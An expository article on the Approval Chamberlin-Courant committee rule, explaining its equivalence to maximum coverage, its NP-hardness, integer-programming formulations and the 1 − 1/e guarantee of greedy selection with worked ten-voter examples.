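# Approval Chamberlin-Courant committee selection as maximum coverage, and the limits of greedy selection

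## The voting rule and the terms needed to discuss it

The Approval Chamberlin-Courant rule elects a committee of fixed size. Voters mark the candidates they find acceptable, and the rule chooses the committee that gives as many voters as possible at least one member they marked. A voter with one acceptable member on the committee counts as much as a voter with five. The rule comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions. Computer scientists became interested in it because the winning committee, though easy to describe, can be extremely hard to find in a large election.

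### Ballots, committees and coverage

An approval ballot is the set of candidates a voter finds acceptable, with no ranking among them. An election has n voters, m candidates and k seats, and a committee is a set of exactly k candidates. In *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, a book-length survey of rules for such elections, Lackner and Skowron (2020) let voters approve as many candidates as they like and note that approving takes much less effort than ranking everyone. However, a blank next to a name may mean opposition or mere indifference, and voters cannot indicate that two candidates would be useful only as a pair.

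A committee covers a voter if the voter approves at least one of its members. The coverage of a committee is the number of voters it covers, and this number is its score under the rule. With App(i) for the ballot of voter i and W for the committee, the score is

cov(W) = |{ i : App(i) ∩ W ≠ ∅ }|

that is, the number of voters i whose ballot has at least one candidate in common with W. One can reach the same number by adding up min(1, |App(i) ∩ W|) over all voters: each voter contributes 1 if the committee has one or more of their approved candidates, and 0 otherwise. The rule elects a committee with the highest coverage any k candidates can achieve, a figure abbreviated as OPT. Several committees may tie for it, in which case Lackner and Skowron count them all as winners.

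### An election with ten voters

Suppose ten voters must fill two seats from four candidates, and vote as follows.

| Candidate | Voters who approve | Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 7 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 | 6 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| D | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 5 |

Multi-winner approval voting fills the two seats with the candidates who have the most approvals, A and B. Everyone who approves B also approves A, so adding B covers no new voters, and the committee covers seven voters. There are only six possible pairs, so the rest are easy to check.

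| Committee | Approvals of both members, added up | Voters covered | Voters left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 13 | 7 | 5, 9, 10 |
| A, C | 12 | 8 | 9, 10 |
| A, D | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| B, C | 11 | 8 | 9, 10 |
| B, D | 11 | 8 | 4, 5 |
| C, D | 10 | 10 | none |

The best committee is C and D, which covers all ten voters, so OPT = 10. C and D are the two least popular candidates, but no voter approves both, so each of their approvals covers a different voter. Any method that scores candidates separately and adds the scores ignores overlap between their supporters. Greedy selection, which fills the seats one at a time and counts only newly covered voters, does better but still ends with A and D.

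### Where the rule came from

Thorvald Thiele, a Danish astronomer and mathematician, described the approval version in 1895, before it had its current name, as one of a family of election methods. According to *Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods* (Janson, 2016), Thiele supposed that a voter who sees j approved candidates elected feels a satisfaction f(j), and he wanted the committee with the largest total satisfaction. He thought the right f depends on what the committee is for. In a governing body, each further member matters as much as the first, so f(j) = j and the candidates with the most approvals win. For a committee that is to investigate a question thoroughly, he saw no point in seating several people of the same opinion, so f(j) = 1 for all j ≥ 1. Thiele called this the "weak" method, and it is the Approval Chamberlin-Courant rule. He intended an intermediate, proportional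 method, with f(j) = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/j, for bodies that represent a society.

On the ten ballots above, these three choices of f elect different committees. The first elects A and B, the weak method elects C and D, and the proportional method elects A and D. Under the proportional method, A and D have a total satisfaction of 10.5, and the next-best committees have 10.

Nearly ninety years later, Chamberlin and Courant (1983), in *Representative Deliberations and Representative Decisions*, proposed a rule of the same kind for voters who rank the candidates. It adapts the Borda count, in which a candidate earns m − 1 points from a voter who ranks them first, m − 2 from a voter who ranks them second, and so on down to 0. In their version, only each voter's highest-ranked committee member earns points from that voter. If an approved member is instead worth 1 point and any other member 0, the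 result is coverage. Procaccia, Rosenschein and Zohar (2008), in *On the complexity of achieving proportional representation*, studied this approval version and showed how hard its winners are to compute. According to Skowron and Faliszewski (2017), in *Chamberlin–Courant Rule with Approval Ballots*, the link to Thiele was noticed only afterwards.

The rule has an obvious weakness for electing a parliament, which Skowron and Faliszewski illustrate with three seats and five candidates. If 98% of voters approve the first three candidates, 1% approve only the fourth and 1% only the fifth, the rule elects one of the popular three along with the fourth and the fifth, so 2% of voters get two of the three seats. To correct this, Chamberlin and Courant proposed weighting each member's vote in the chamber by the number of voters the member represents. In 1995, the political scientist Burt Monroe proposed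 that each member should represent about the same number of voters. Skowron and Faliszewski think that without such changes the rule suits deliberation, where the aim is to include as many opinions as possible, much better than majority decisions. It also suits choices outside politics, such as a company deciding which few phone models to build. A typical customer buys one phone or none, so a second attractive model earns nothing more from that customer.

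### Why the winning committee is hard to find

The ten-voter election needed six comparisons. In general, the number of possible committees is the binomial coefficient "m choose k", m!/(k!(m − k)!), which grows very fast. Thiele counted 30,045,015 committees for 30 candidates and 10 seats, and for practical use proposed shortcuts that add or eliminate candidates one by one. A modern computer could score that many committees in a moment, but larger elections can still have too many to check. The times below assume a machine that scores a billion committees a second.

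| Candidates | Seats | Possible committees | Time to score them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 53,130 | 0.05 milliseconds |
| 50 | 10 | about 10.3 billion | 10 seconds |
| 100 | 20 | about 5.4 × 10^20 | 17,000 years |
| 200 | 40 | about 2.1 × 10^42 | 6.5 × 10^25 years |

Doubling both the number of candidates and the number of seats more than squares the number of possible committees, so a computer a thousand times faster would barely help. The number of voters matters much less, because doubling it only about doubles the time needed to score each committee.

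Complexity theory makes this distinction precise. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most a fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube, even on the worst input of that size. Here the input is in effect a grid of n voters by m candidates with a tick for every approval. For an input of size 400, a cubic algorithm needs 64 million steps. An exponential algorithm that takes 2^400 steps needs more than 10^100, which, as Procaccia and colleagues remark, exceeds the number of particles in the known universe. A running time that grows as the hundredth power of the input size would also count as polynomial, but the standard still separates methods that cope with growing inputs from methods that amount to trying everything.

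P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" answer has evidence that can be checked in polynomial time, however long that evidence takes to find. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) illustrates the difference with Sudoku, where solving a puzzle can be painstaking but checking a completed grid takes seconds. The question "is there a committee of k candidates that covers at least T voters?" is in NP because anyone can check a proposed committee by going through the ballots once, although this doesn't provide a way to find such a committee.

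A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for all of them. Procaccia and colleagues proved that electing a committee by this rule is NP-hard. Their proof starts from Exact 3-Cover, a problem already known to be NP-hard. The input is a set of points, whose number is divisible by three, and a list of triples of those points. The task is to decide whether one can pick triples from the list that contain every point exactly once.

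An Exact 3-Cover instance becomes an election if every point is a voter and every triple is a candidate approved by exactly the three voters in it. With n voters, the committee size k is n/3. Each member covers only three voters, so a committee covers all n voters exactly when its triples contain every point once. For example, with six points and the triples {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, k is 2 and the first and third candidates cover all six voters. An algorithm that always found the best committee in polynomial time would therefore solve Exact 3-Cover, and so every problem in NP, in polynomial time.

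The theorem implies that, unless P = NP, no fast method finds the best committee in every election of every size. Procaccia and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that the rule is probably unusable in practice because nobody can accept even a small risk of an election result that takes centuries to compute. NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs, and they grant that integer programming, a standard optimisation technique, can solve such problems with reasonable efficiency on average. Their proof also requires the number of seats to grow with the election. For a fixed k there are at most m^k committees, and trying them all takes polynomial time.

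### Settling for a share of the best coverage

When the best committee is too hard to compute, one can look for a committee that is provably not much worse. The approximation ratio of an algorithm is the smallest share of OPT that it achieves across all inputs. An algorithm with ratio 0.8 may often find the best committee, and it always returns one with at least 80% of the best coverage.

We therefore can't infer much about a ratio from one good result. On the ten ballots above, the two most approved candidates cover 7 voters out of a possible 10, or 70%. In another election with ten seats, ten candidates share the same 101 supporters, and nine others each have 100 supporters who approve no one else. The ten most approved candidates cover 101 voters, but replacing nine of them with the nine others would cover 1,001, so the share is only about 10%. With more seats, the same construction brings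 the share as close to zero as we like. Picking the most approved candidates therefore guarantees no fixed ratio above zero across all committee sizes.

Greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e of OPT, or about 63.2%, where e is the constant 2.718.... This is a share of the best possible coverage, not of the electorate, so if the best committee would cover 600 of 1,000 voters, greedy selection covers at least 380. In 1998 the computer scientist Uriel Feige proved that no polynomial-time algorithm has a better ratio unless P = NP. Skowron and Faliszewski cite the two results together as the starting point for any further work on computing the rule. They also mention that Chamberlin and Courant's version with rankings and Borda points has a polynomial-time approximation scheme, which means that polynomial-time algorithms can reach any ratio short of 1. The approval version is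 therefore harder to approximate, even though an approval ballot is simpler to fill in than a ranking.

Feige's theorem depends on P being different from NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody had proved as of late November 2026. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability at 96%, a day after Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of its algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held roughly that deciding whether a logical formula can be made true takes time exponential in its number of variables. Every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis now rests on a false premise. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071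 variables and clauses, so it speeds up no input that a computer could store. The hypothesis would have implied that P and NP differ, but its failure does not make them equal. Feige's theorem does not assume the hypothesis, so the 1 − 1/e limit is unaffected.

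## Why electing this committee is the maximum coverage problem

The maximum coverage problem is to choose k sets from a family so that their union is as large as possible. For example, a city that can fit pothole detectors to k of its bus routes wants the routes that together pass along the most streets. Each route is a set of streets, and a street on two chosen routes counts once. Electing a committee by the Approval Chamberlin-Courant rule is the same problem, so results about maximum coverage apply directly to these elections.

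### From ballots to sets and back

We can treat an election as a coverage problem by making each voter an element and each candidate c the set N(c) of voters who approve c. Conversely, we can treat a coverage problem as an election by making each element a voter and each set a candidate, with each voter approving exactly the sets that contain them. Applying one translation after the other gives back the original problem.

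The ten-voter election becomes four sets:

A = {1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8}
B = {1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8}
C = {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}
D = {6, 7, 8, 9, 10}

The same information fits in a table with a 1 for every approval and a 0 everywhere else.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
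| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rows are the sets and the columns are the ballots. For example, column 4 has a 1 for A and for C, so voter 4's ballot is {A, C}. Choosing a committee means choosing k rows, and the committee covers every voter whose column has a 1 in at least one of those rows. The committee {C, D} covers every voter, but {A, D} misses voter 5, whose column has a 0 in both rows.

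The proof that scores agree takes one step. A committee W covers voter i exactly when some member c of W is on i's ballot. But c is on i's ballot exactly when i belongs to N(c), so W covers i exactly when i belongs to the union of its members' sets. Counting such voters gives

cov(W) = | ⋃ N(c) |, with the union taken over all c in W.

This correspondence holds for every committee. Maximum coverage usually allows at most k sets, while a committee has exactly k members, but adding a candidate never lowers coverage, so any remaining candidates can fill the empty seats. Two candidates may have the same supporters, so the family of sets has to allow duplicates. A voter who approves nobody becomes an element in no set, so no committee can cover that voter.

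Because the scores are equal, algorithms and their approximation ratios both carry over. A method that always finds k sets whose union is at least 63% of the largest possible size also finds committees that score at least 63% of OPT. Many other translations used in complexity theory preserve only yes-or-no answers, so a ratio proved for one problem may not apply to the other.

Hardness results carry over from maximum coverage too. Feige proved his 1998 theorem for sets. Dudycz, Manurangsi and colleagues restate his construction as an election in *Tight Approximation for Proportional Approval Voting* and extend it to other rules in Thiele's family. They describe the Approval Chamberlin-Courant rule by the weights (1, 0, 0, ...), so a voter's first approved member is worth 1 and each further one is worth nothing. The equivalence with coverage depends on these all-or-nothing weights. Under Borda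 points, a member can partly satisfy a voter, so Feige's limit does not apply to that version.

### Covering everyone is already hard

Set cover is the problem of covering every element with as few sets as possible. Its yes-or-no version is whether some k of the given sets together contain all n elements. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues, 2025) credits Hochbaum and Pathria with using set cover to prove that maximum coverage is hard. To reduce set cover to maximum coverage, we translate the sets into an election, find a k-member committee with the highest coverage, and check whether it covers all n voters. The answer to the set cover question is yes if it does and no otherwise.

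Set cover is NP-hard because it includes Exact 3-Cover as the special case where every set is a triple and k = n/3. This gives a second proof that electing the winning committee is NP-hard. It also shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always tell whether a committee covering everyone exists.

We can find the smallest set cover by running an exact method for maximum coverage with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the best committee covers every voter. In the ten-voter election, one candidate covers at most seven voters and two can cover all ten, so the smallest cover has two sets.

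Skowron and Faliszewski point out that the problem remains NP-hard even when no voter approves more than two candidates. If candidates are road junctions and each voter is a road joining the two candidates they approve, then finding k junctions that together touch every road is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. If every voter approves just one candidate, no two candidates share supporters, so the k most approved candidates are optimal.

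Requiring long ballots doesn't make the problem easier either. One can take any hard set cover problem and give each voter p − 1 extra candidates whom nobody else approves. Every voter then approves at least p candidates, but no committee needs the extra ones, since any of a voter's original candidates also covers that voter and may cover others.

### Writing the election as an integer program

An integer program consists of variables that take whole-number values, linear constraints on them, and a linear quantity to maximise or minimise. According to Lackner and Skowron, giving such a program to a general-purpose solver is the most common way to compute NP-hard committee rules. They print a program for Thiele's proportional method and note that changing the objective adapts it to his other methods. For coverage it simplifies to this:

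maximise x₁ + x₂ + ... + xₙ

subject to

(1) the sum of y_c over all candidates c equals k
(2) xᵢ ≤ the sum of y_c over all candidates c in App(i), for every voter i
(3) every y_c is 0 or 1
(4) every xᵢ is 0 or 1

The variable y_c is 1 if candidate c has a seat, and xᵢ is 1 if the program counts voter i as covered. Constraint (1) fills exactly k seats. Constraint (2) keeps xᵢ at 0 when none of voter i's approved candidates has a seat, because the right-hand side is then 0. For voter 5, who approves only C, the constraint is x₅ ≤ y_C. For voter 4 it is x₄ ≤ y_A + y_C, so a seat for either A or C allows x₄ to be 1. Maximising the sum sets xᵢ to 1 whenever the constraints allow it, which the constraints alone don't require.

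Constraint (2) has to be an inequality. With an equals sign, it would rule out any committee with two members approved by the same voter i, because xᵢ would have to be 2.

Constraint (3) rules out fractional seats. If each xᵢ can instead take any value from 0 to 1, the problem becomes a linear program. Polynomial-time algorithms can solve it, but the solution may not be a committee. Suppose there are four candidates, two seats and six voters, each of whom approves a different pair. Every committee leaves out only the voter who approves the other two candidates, so OPT = 5. In the linear program, giving each candidate half a seat covers all six voters, because each voter approves two candidates. The fractional optimum is never below OPT, so solvers use it as an upper bound to discard large groups of committees without scoring each one.

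Constraint (4) limits xᵢ to 1, so the program counts each voter at most once. This limit is the only difference between coverage and multi-winner approval voting. Without it, the program would add up approvals and elect the k most approved candidates, which in the ten-voter election are A and B, with 13 approvals between them.

The integer program lets one use decades of work on solvers, but it does not avoid NP-hardness, since solving integer programs is NP-hard in general.

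### Voters with different weights

Some voters may count for more than others. If voter i has weight wᵢ ≥ 0, the weighted coverage of a committee is the total weight of the voters it covers. Only the integer program's objective changes, becoming w₁x₁ + ... + wₙxₙ. If the ten-voter election fills one seat and all voters have weight 1, A wins by covering seven voters. If voter 5 instead has weight 4, C wins with a weighted coverage of 8 to A's 7.

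A voter with weight 3 has the same effect as three voters with identical ballots, so one can shrink a large election by merging identical ballots into weighted voters. The ten voters cast only five different ballots: {A, B, C} three times, {A, C} once, {C} once, {A, B, D} three times and {D} twice. Five weighted voters can therefore replace them, and the program needs five x variables instead of ten. The weighted version is no easier in general, since equal weights are a special case. Greedy selection keeps its 1 − 1/e guarantee if it counts newly covered weight.

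### Counting the voters left out

Procaccia and colleagues define the rule as minimizing "misrepresentation", where each voter who approves no member of the committee adds one point. The total for a committee W is its number of uncovered voters, n − cov(W), so minimizing it selects the same committees as maximizing coverage.

Approximation guarantees differ between minimising the number of uncovered voters and maximising the number of covered ones. An algorithm for a minimisation problem has a guarantee of factor γ if its result is never more than γ times the minimum. If some committee covers everyone, the minimum is 0, so the algorithm must find a committee that covers everyone, whatever γ is. A guarantee of 63% of the best coverage would allow it to leave out up to 37% of the voters.

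No polynomial-time algorithm can have such a guarantee unless P = NP, even if γ is a million or grows with n. If one did, we could decide any set cover problem by running it and checking whether it left anyone out. According to Lackner and Skowron, Thiele's proportional method does have a polynomial-time algorithm that keeps the corresponding loss within 2.36 times the minimum.

A minimisation guarantee, even if one were available, would not always be better than the guarantee of greedy selection. The table compares the two, using a hypothetical factor of 2 for minimisation.

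| Voters the best committee leaves out | Coverage guaranteed by factor 2 | Coverage guaranteed by greedy selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 63.2% |
| 5% | 90% | 60.1% |
| 20% | 60% | 50.6% |
| 50% | 0% | 31.6% |

A guarantee of leaving out at most twice as many voters as the best committee is stronger than a guarantee of covering at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as many when the best committee leaves out less than about 27% of voters. Above that it is weaker, and at 50% it guarantees nothing. A guarantee stated as a difference in the number of voters is equally strong whether it counts the voters covered or those left out. A committee that covers at most 20 fewer voters than the best one also leaves out at most 20 more.

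### What coverage ignores

The equivalence shows how to compute the rule, but not whether coverage is the right thing to maximise. *Selecting Interlacing Committees* (2025) uses a common classification of aims into excellence, diversity and proportionality, and measures diversity by coverage. In an example from Lackner and Skowron, each aim leads to a different committee. There are three seats and 100 voters, of whom 66 approve a, b and c, 33 approve only d, and one approves only e. The most approved candidates are a, b and c, while a proportional committee is a, b and d. Coverage is highest with a, d and e, which gives the one voter who approves e as many seats as the 66 who approve a, b and c.

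In Skowron and Faliszewski's example, 98% of the voters approve c1, c2 and c3, 1% approve only c4, and 1% approve only c5. With 300 voters, these groups have 294, three and three members. Once c1 has a seat, adding c2 or c3 covers no more voters, while adding c4 or c5 covers three more.

| Committee | Voters covered | Total approvals | Score under Monroe's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| c1, c2, c3 | 294 | 882 | 294 |
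| c1, c2, c4 | 297 | 591 | 203 |
| c1, c4, c5 | 300 | 300 | 106 |

The winning committee has about a third as many approvals as c1, c2 and c3 together. With k seats, this share can fall to about 1/k but no lower, because the best committee covers at least as many voters as approve the most approved candidate. That candidate has at least 1/k of the combined approvals of the k most approved candidates. Lackner and Skowron report that the proportional method's guaranteed share shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√k.

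This outcome follows from the aim of diversity. Lackner and Skowron consider electorates that split into parties, where voters approve all of their own party's candidates and nobody else. They define disjoint diversity as the requirement that some winning committee include a candidate from each of the k largest parties, whatever their sizes. The 300 voters form three such parties, so disjoint diversity requires giving seats to c4 and c5. Among rules that rank committees, the Approval Chamberlin-Courant rule is the only non-trivial one that satisfies disjoint diversity, treats all voters equally and all candidates equally, gives consistent results when separate electorates are merged, and meets a few technical conditions.

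With the weighted votes that Chamberlin and Courant proposed, c1 has 294 votes against three each for c4 and c5, so the majority wins every decision. However, a member's voting power need not be proportional to their weight. If three members hold 49, 49 and 2 votes, any two of them form a majority, so the member with 2 votes has as much power as the others. Approval ballots also make the weights ambiguous, because a voter may approve several members without preferring one. If the ten voters elect A and D, A could hold anywhere from four to seven votes, because voters 6, 7 and 8 approve both.

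Monroe's rule assigns every voter to one committee member, and each member must receive n/k voters, rounded up or down. A committee's score is the largest number of voters that such an assignment can give to a member they approve. With 300 voters and three seats, c1 can represent only 100 voters, so c2 and c3 add to the score even when c1 is on the committee, and the majority takes all three seats. The six voters in the small parties then approve no one on the committee.

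The limit on group sizes also means that Monroe's rule is not a maximum coverage problem, and it makes even a given committee harder to score. Procaccia and colleagues show that a simple reading of the procedure Monroe sketched for balancing the groups can loop forever with three voters and three members. They replace it with an efficient method from transport planning.

One can also keep the rule and use it where seats carry no power, as in the choice of phone models. Lindeboom and colleagues consider online platforms such as Polis, where people post statements and vote on each other's, and a few statements have to summarise the discussion. They argue that a diverse summary is more inclusive, shows more participants that their input counts, gives a broader picture of opinion and provides better material for further debate. These are good reasons to cover as many people as possible, but readers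 would also need to know how many people support each statement, or they might think a view held by 1% is as common as one held by 98%.

### Proposals that go beyond counting covered voters

Coverage also doesn't count a voter's approved members beyond the first. If all voters approve one candidate, every committee with this candidate has full coverage, and the remaining k − 1 seats can go to people nobody approves. *Beyond Lower Quota* (2026) introduces a rule, Adams-AV, that chooses among the committees with the highest coverage. In one of the paper's examples, with five voters and two seats, two committees cover everyone, and Adams-AV elects the one that also gives a voter a second approved member.

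*Diverse Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Chingoma, Grossi and colleagues, 2026) objects that coverage treats voters only as individuals, although people belong to communities. The paper considers groups of at least n/k voters who all approve a common candidate. An existing condition, justified representation, requires the committee to cover at least one voter in each such group, and the paper studies two stricter versions. Semi-strong justified representation requires the committee to cover every voter in the group. Strong justified representation requires a single committee member whom the whole group approves.

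Any committee that covers all voters meets the semi-strong condition, but if full coverage is impossible, a committee with the highest coverage may fail it. Sometimes no committee meets either condition. For example, in one election with three seats, four candidates each have enough supporters to claim a seat. In the 300-voter election, electing any one of c1, c2 and c3 satisfies both conditions, because only the majority is large enough to count as a group. The other two seats can go to any candidates, so the tiny parties may win seats under these conditions but are not guaranteed any.

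Chingoma and colleagues therefore measure what share of the groups' claims a committee meets. For the strong condition, a greedy algorithm achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible score, and again no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP. For the semi-strong condition, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the best possible score if the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about networks, is true.

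They also propose distinctive representation, a condition meant to keep out bland candidates whom almost everyone finds acceptable. It requires justified representation and that every member have exactly n/k supporters, rounded up. Such a committee may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-complete. A local version can always be achieved in polynomial time. The method starts from a committee with justified representation and swaps members for outsiders whose support is closer to n/k, as long as justified representation survives and no candidate with at least n/k supporters is replaced by one with fewer. In tests on data from US Supreme Court opinions, this method was one of the two best at preserving differences between voters' ballots, and its coverage was reasonable compared with the other rules.

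## How greedy selection works, why it reaches 1 − 1/e, and when it does no better

Finding a committee with maximum coverage is NP-hard. Greedy selection is the usual substitute for an exact search, and it never removes a candidate it has already chosen.

### Filling one seat at a time

The procedure has four steps:

1. Start with an empty committee, so that every voter is uncovered.
2. For each candidate without a seat, count the uncovered voters who approve them. This count is the candidate's marginal gain.
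3. Give the next seat to a candidate with the largest marginal gain, and cross off the voters who approve that candidate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all k seats are full.

Ties can be broken arbitrarily, and once every voter is covered, any candidates can fill the remaining seats. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) treats the procedure as a voting rule in its own right and calls it Greedy Approval Voting.

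In the ten-voter election, the marginal gains are as follows.

| Seat | Gain of A | Gain of B | Gain of C | Gain of D | Winner | Voters covered so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | A | 7 |
| Second | seated | 0 | 1 | 2 | D | 9 |

Once A has a seat, only voters 5, 9 and 10 are unrepresented. None of them approves B, voter 5 approves C, and voters 9 and 10 approve D. Greedy selection therefore chooses A and D, who represent one voter fewer than the best committee. A is the best committee of one but is not in the best committee of two, so a method that fills the first seat as well as possible and never revises it must miss the best pair.

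Each of the k rounds goes through the grid of n voters by m candidates at most once, so the procedure checks at most k × m × n entries. With 10,000 voters, 200 candidates and 40 seats, that is 80 million entries, which a computer can check in about a second. Keeping a running total of each candidate's uncovered supporters avoids most of this counting. When a voter becomes covered, we subtract one from the total of every candidate on that voter's ballot. Since this happens at most once per voter, the updates take time proportional to the number of approvals in the election.

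### Marginal gains never grow

The guarantee depends on a property of coverage called submodularity. A score is submodular if a candidate's marginal gain never grows as the committee grows. In symbols, if every member of committee S also belongs to committee T, and c belongs to neither, then

cov(S ∪ {c}) − cov(S) ≥ cov(T ∪ {c}) − cov(T)

Here S and T can have any number of members, since greedy selection passes through committees that are still incomplete.

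Coverage has this property. N(c) is the set of voters who approve c. The left-hand side counts the voters in N(c) whom S leaves uncovered, and the right-hand side counts those whom T leaves uncovered. Because T includes all of S, any voter T leaves uncovered is also uncovered under S, so the right-hand count is never larger. In the ten-voter election, seating A lowers the gain of C from 5 to 1 and the gain of D from 5 to 2.

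*Separating Coverage and Submodular* (Filmus, Schwartz and Smal, 2024) gives an equivalent definition of submodularity that compares whole committees: cov(S) + cov(T) ≥ cov(S ∪ T) + cov(S ∩ T) for any S and T. With S = {A} and T = {C}, the left side is 7 + 5 = 12 and the right side is 8 + 0 = 8. The left side is larger by 4 because voters 1 to 4 approve both candidates and so count twice there. Coverage is also monotone, meaning that adding a candidate never lowers it.

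A small change to the score can destroy submodularity. Suppose a voter counted as covered only if the committee included at least two candidates they approved. No candidate would add coverage as the first member, but a candidate could add coverage later, once another candidate approved by some of the same voters had been chosen. Greedy selection would have no basis for choosing the first member and no approximation guarantee.

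Submodularity also makes the procedure faster. Because gains never grow, a candidate's gain from an earlier round is an upper bound on their current gain. We can therefore start each round by recounting the candidate with the highest earlier gain. If their new gain is at least as high as everyone else's earlier gain, they get the seat and we don't need to recount anyone else.

### Why greedy selection covers at least 1 − 1/e of the best

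The proof tracks the shortfall OPT − gᵢ, where gᵢ is the number of voters greedy selection has covered after i picks, so g₀ = 0.

(1) The best committee covers OPT voters. Greedy selection has covered gᵢ voters in total, so at least OPT − gᵢ of the best committee's voters are still uncovered.

(2) The k members of the best committee together cover all of these voters, so at least one member covers at least 1/k of them. That member's marginal gain is at least (OPT − gᵢ)/k.

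(3) Greedy selection picks a candidate with the largest gain, so gᵢ₊₁ − gᵢ ≥ (OPT − gᵢ)/k.

(4) Each pick therefore removes at least a k-th of the shortfall: OPT − gᵢ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 1/k)(OPT − gᵢ).

(5) Before the first pick, the shortfall equals OPT. After k picks, it is at most (1 − 1/k)^k × OPT, so greedy selection covers at least (1 − (1 − 1/k)^k) × OPT voters.

The constant e comes from the inequality 1 − x ≤ e^(−x). With x = 1/k, it implies that (1 − 1/k)^k is at most 1/e for every k. This proof is essentially the one in Chekuri's 2018 course notes, *CS 583*. Feige gives a shorter version in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (1998), the paper with the impossibility theorem, and calls the result well known.

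Suppose there are three seats and the best committee covers 27 voters. The first pick covers at least 9, which leaves a shortfall of at most 18. If the shortfall is exactly 18, the second pick covers at least 6 more. If that leaves 12, the third covers at least 4 more, for a total of at least 19, or 70.4% of 27. An early pick that covers more than its minimum raises this guaranteed total, because it leaves a smaller shortfall.

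The guarantee falls as the number of seats grows, but it always stays above 1 − 1/e. The values in the last column are rounded up because greedy selection covers a whole number of voters.

| Seats (k) | Guaranteed share of OPT | Voters guaranteed if OPT = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 750 |
| 3 | 0.704 | 704 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 673 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 652 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 634 |
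| Limit for large k | 0.632 | 633 |

In the ten-voter election, with two seats and OPT = 10, the guarantee is 7.5 voters, so greedy selection had to cover at least eight, and it covered nine.

The same reasoning can show how well greedy selection did in a particular election, even when OPT is unknown. At any stage, OPT is at most the number of voters already covered plus the sum of the k largest gains available, because the k members of the best committee can't add more than that. After A takes the first seat, seven voters are covered and the two largest gains are 2 and 1, so no pair of candidates can cover more than ten voters. Greedy selection covers nine, which is at least 90% of OPT.

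The picks don't have to be perfect. If each pick achieves at least 90% of the largest available gain, it removes at least 0.9/k of the shortfall, and the final guarantee becomes 1 − e^(−0.9), or about 59%. So when the gains are estimates, small errors in every round lower the guarantee only a little.

*The Power of Local Search* (Filmus and Ward, 2012) traces the greedy algorithm and its ratio to a 1977 paper by Cornuejols, Fisher and Nemhauser about where to locate bank accounts, written before the name "maximum coverage" existed. In 1978, Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved the guarantee for every monotone submodular score that starts at 0, which is why people usually credit them. Their proof differs from the one above only in step (2), where submodularity ensures that the members' separate gains add up to at least their joint gain. *Analysis of the greedy approach in problems of maximum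 k‐coverage* (Hochbaum and Pathria, 1998) showed that the ratio also holds when each chosen set must meet structural conditions.

### Elections in which greedy selection does no better

For every k, greedy selection covers exactly the guaranteed share of OPT in some elections, so no proof could raise the figures in the table.

An example with three seats can be built with 27 voters. Candidates X, Y and Z have nine supporters each and no supporters in common, so together they cover everyone. Three other candidates, R1, R2 and R3, draw their support from the same 27 voters.

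| | Also approve R1 | Also approve R2 | Also approve R3 | Approve no rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of X | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Supporters of Y | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Supporters of Z | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| All voters | 9 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 27 |

At the start, X, Y, Z and R1 each have a gain of 9, so the first seat can go to R1. R1 shares three supporters with each of X, Y and Z, so their gains fall to 6, which ties them with R2. If R2 gets the second seat, the gains of X, Y and Z fall to 4, which ties them with R3.

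| Seat | Gain of X, Y and Z | Rival with the same gain | Voters covered if the rival wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 each | R1 | 9 |
| Second | 6 each | R2 | 15 |
| Third | 4 each | R3 | 19 |

If every tie goes to the rival, greedy selection covers 19 of the 27 voters, exactly the minimum that the proof allows. It falls short because the first two rivals draw equally on the supporters of X, Y and Z. Each of these rivals adds as many new voters as X, Y or Z would, and after each pick X, Y and Z still have equal gains, so the gains give no reason to prefer them.

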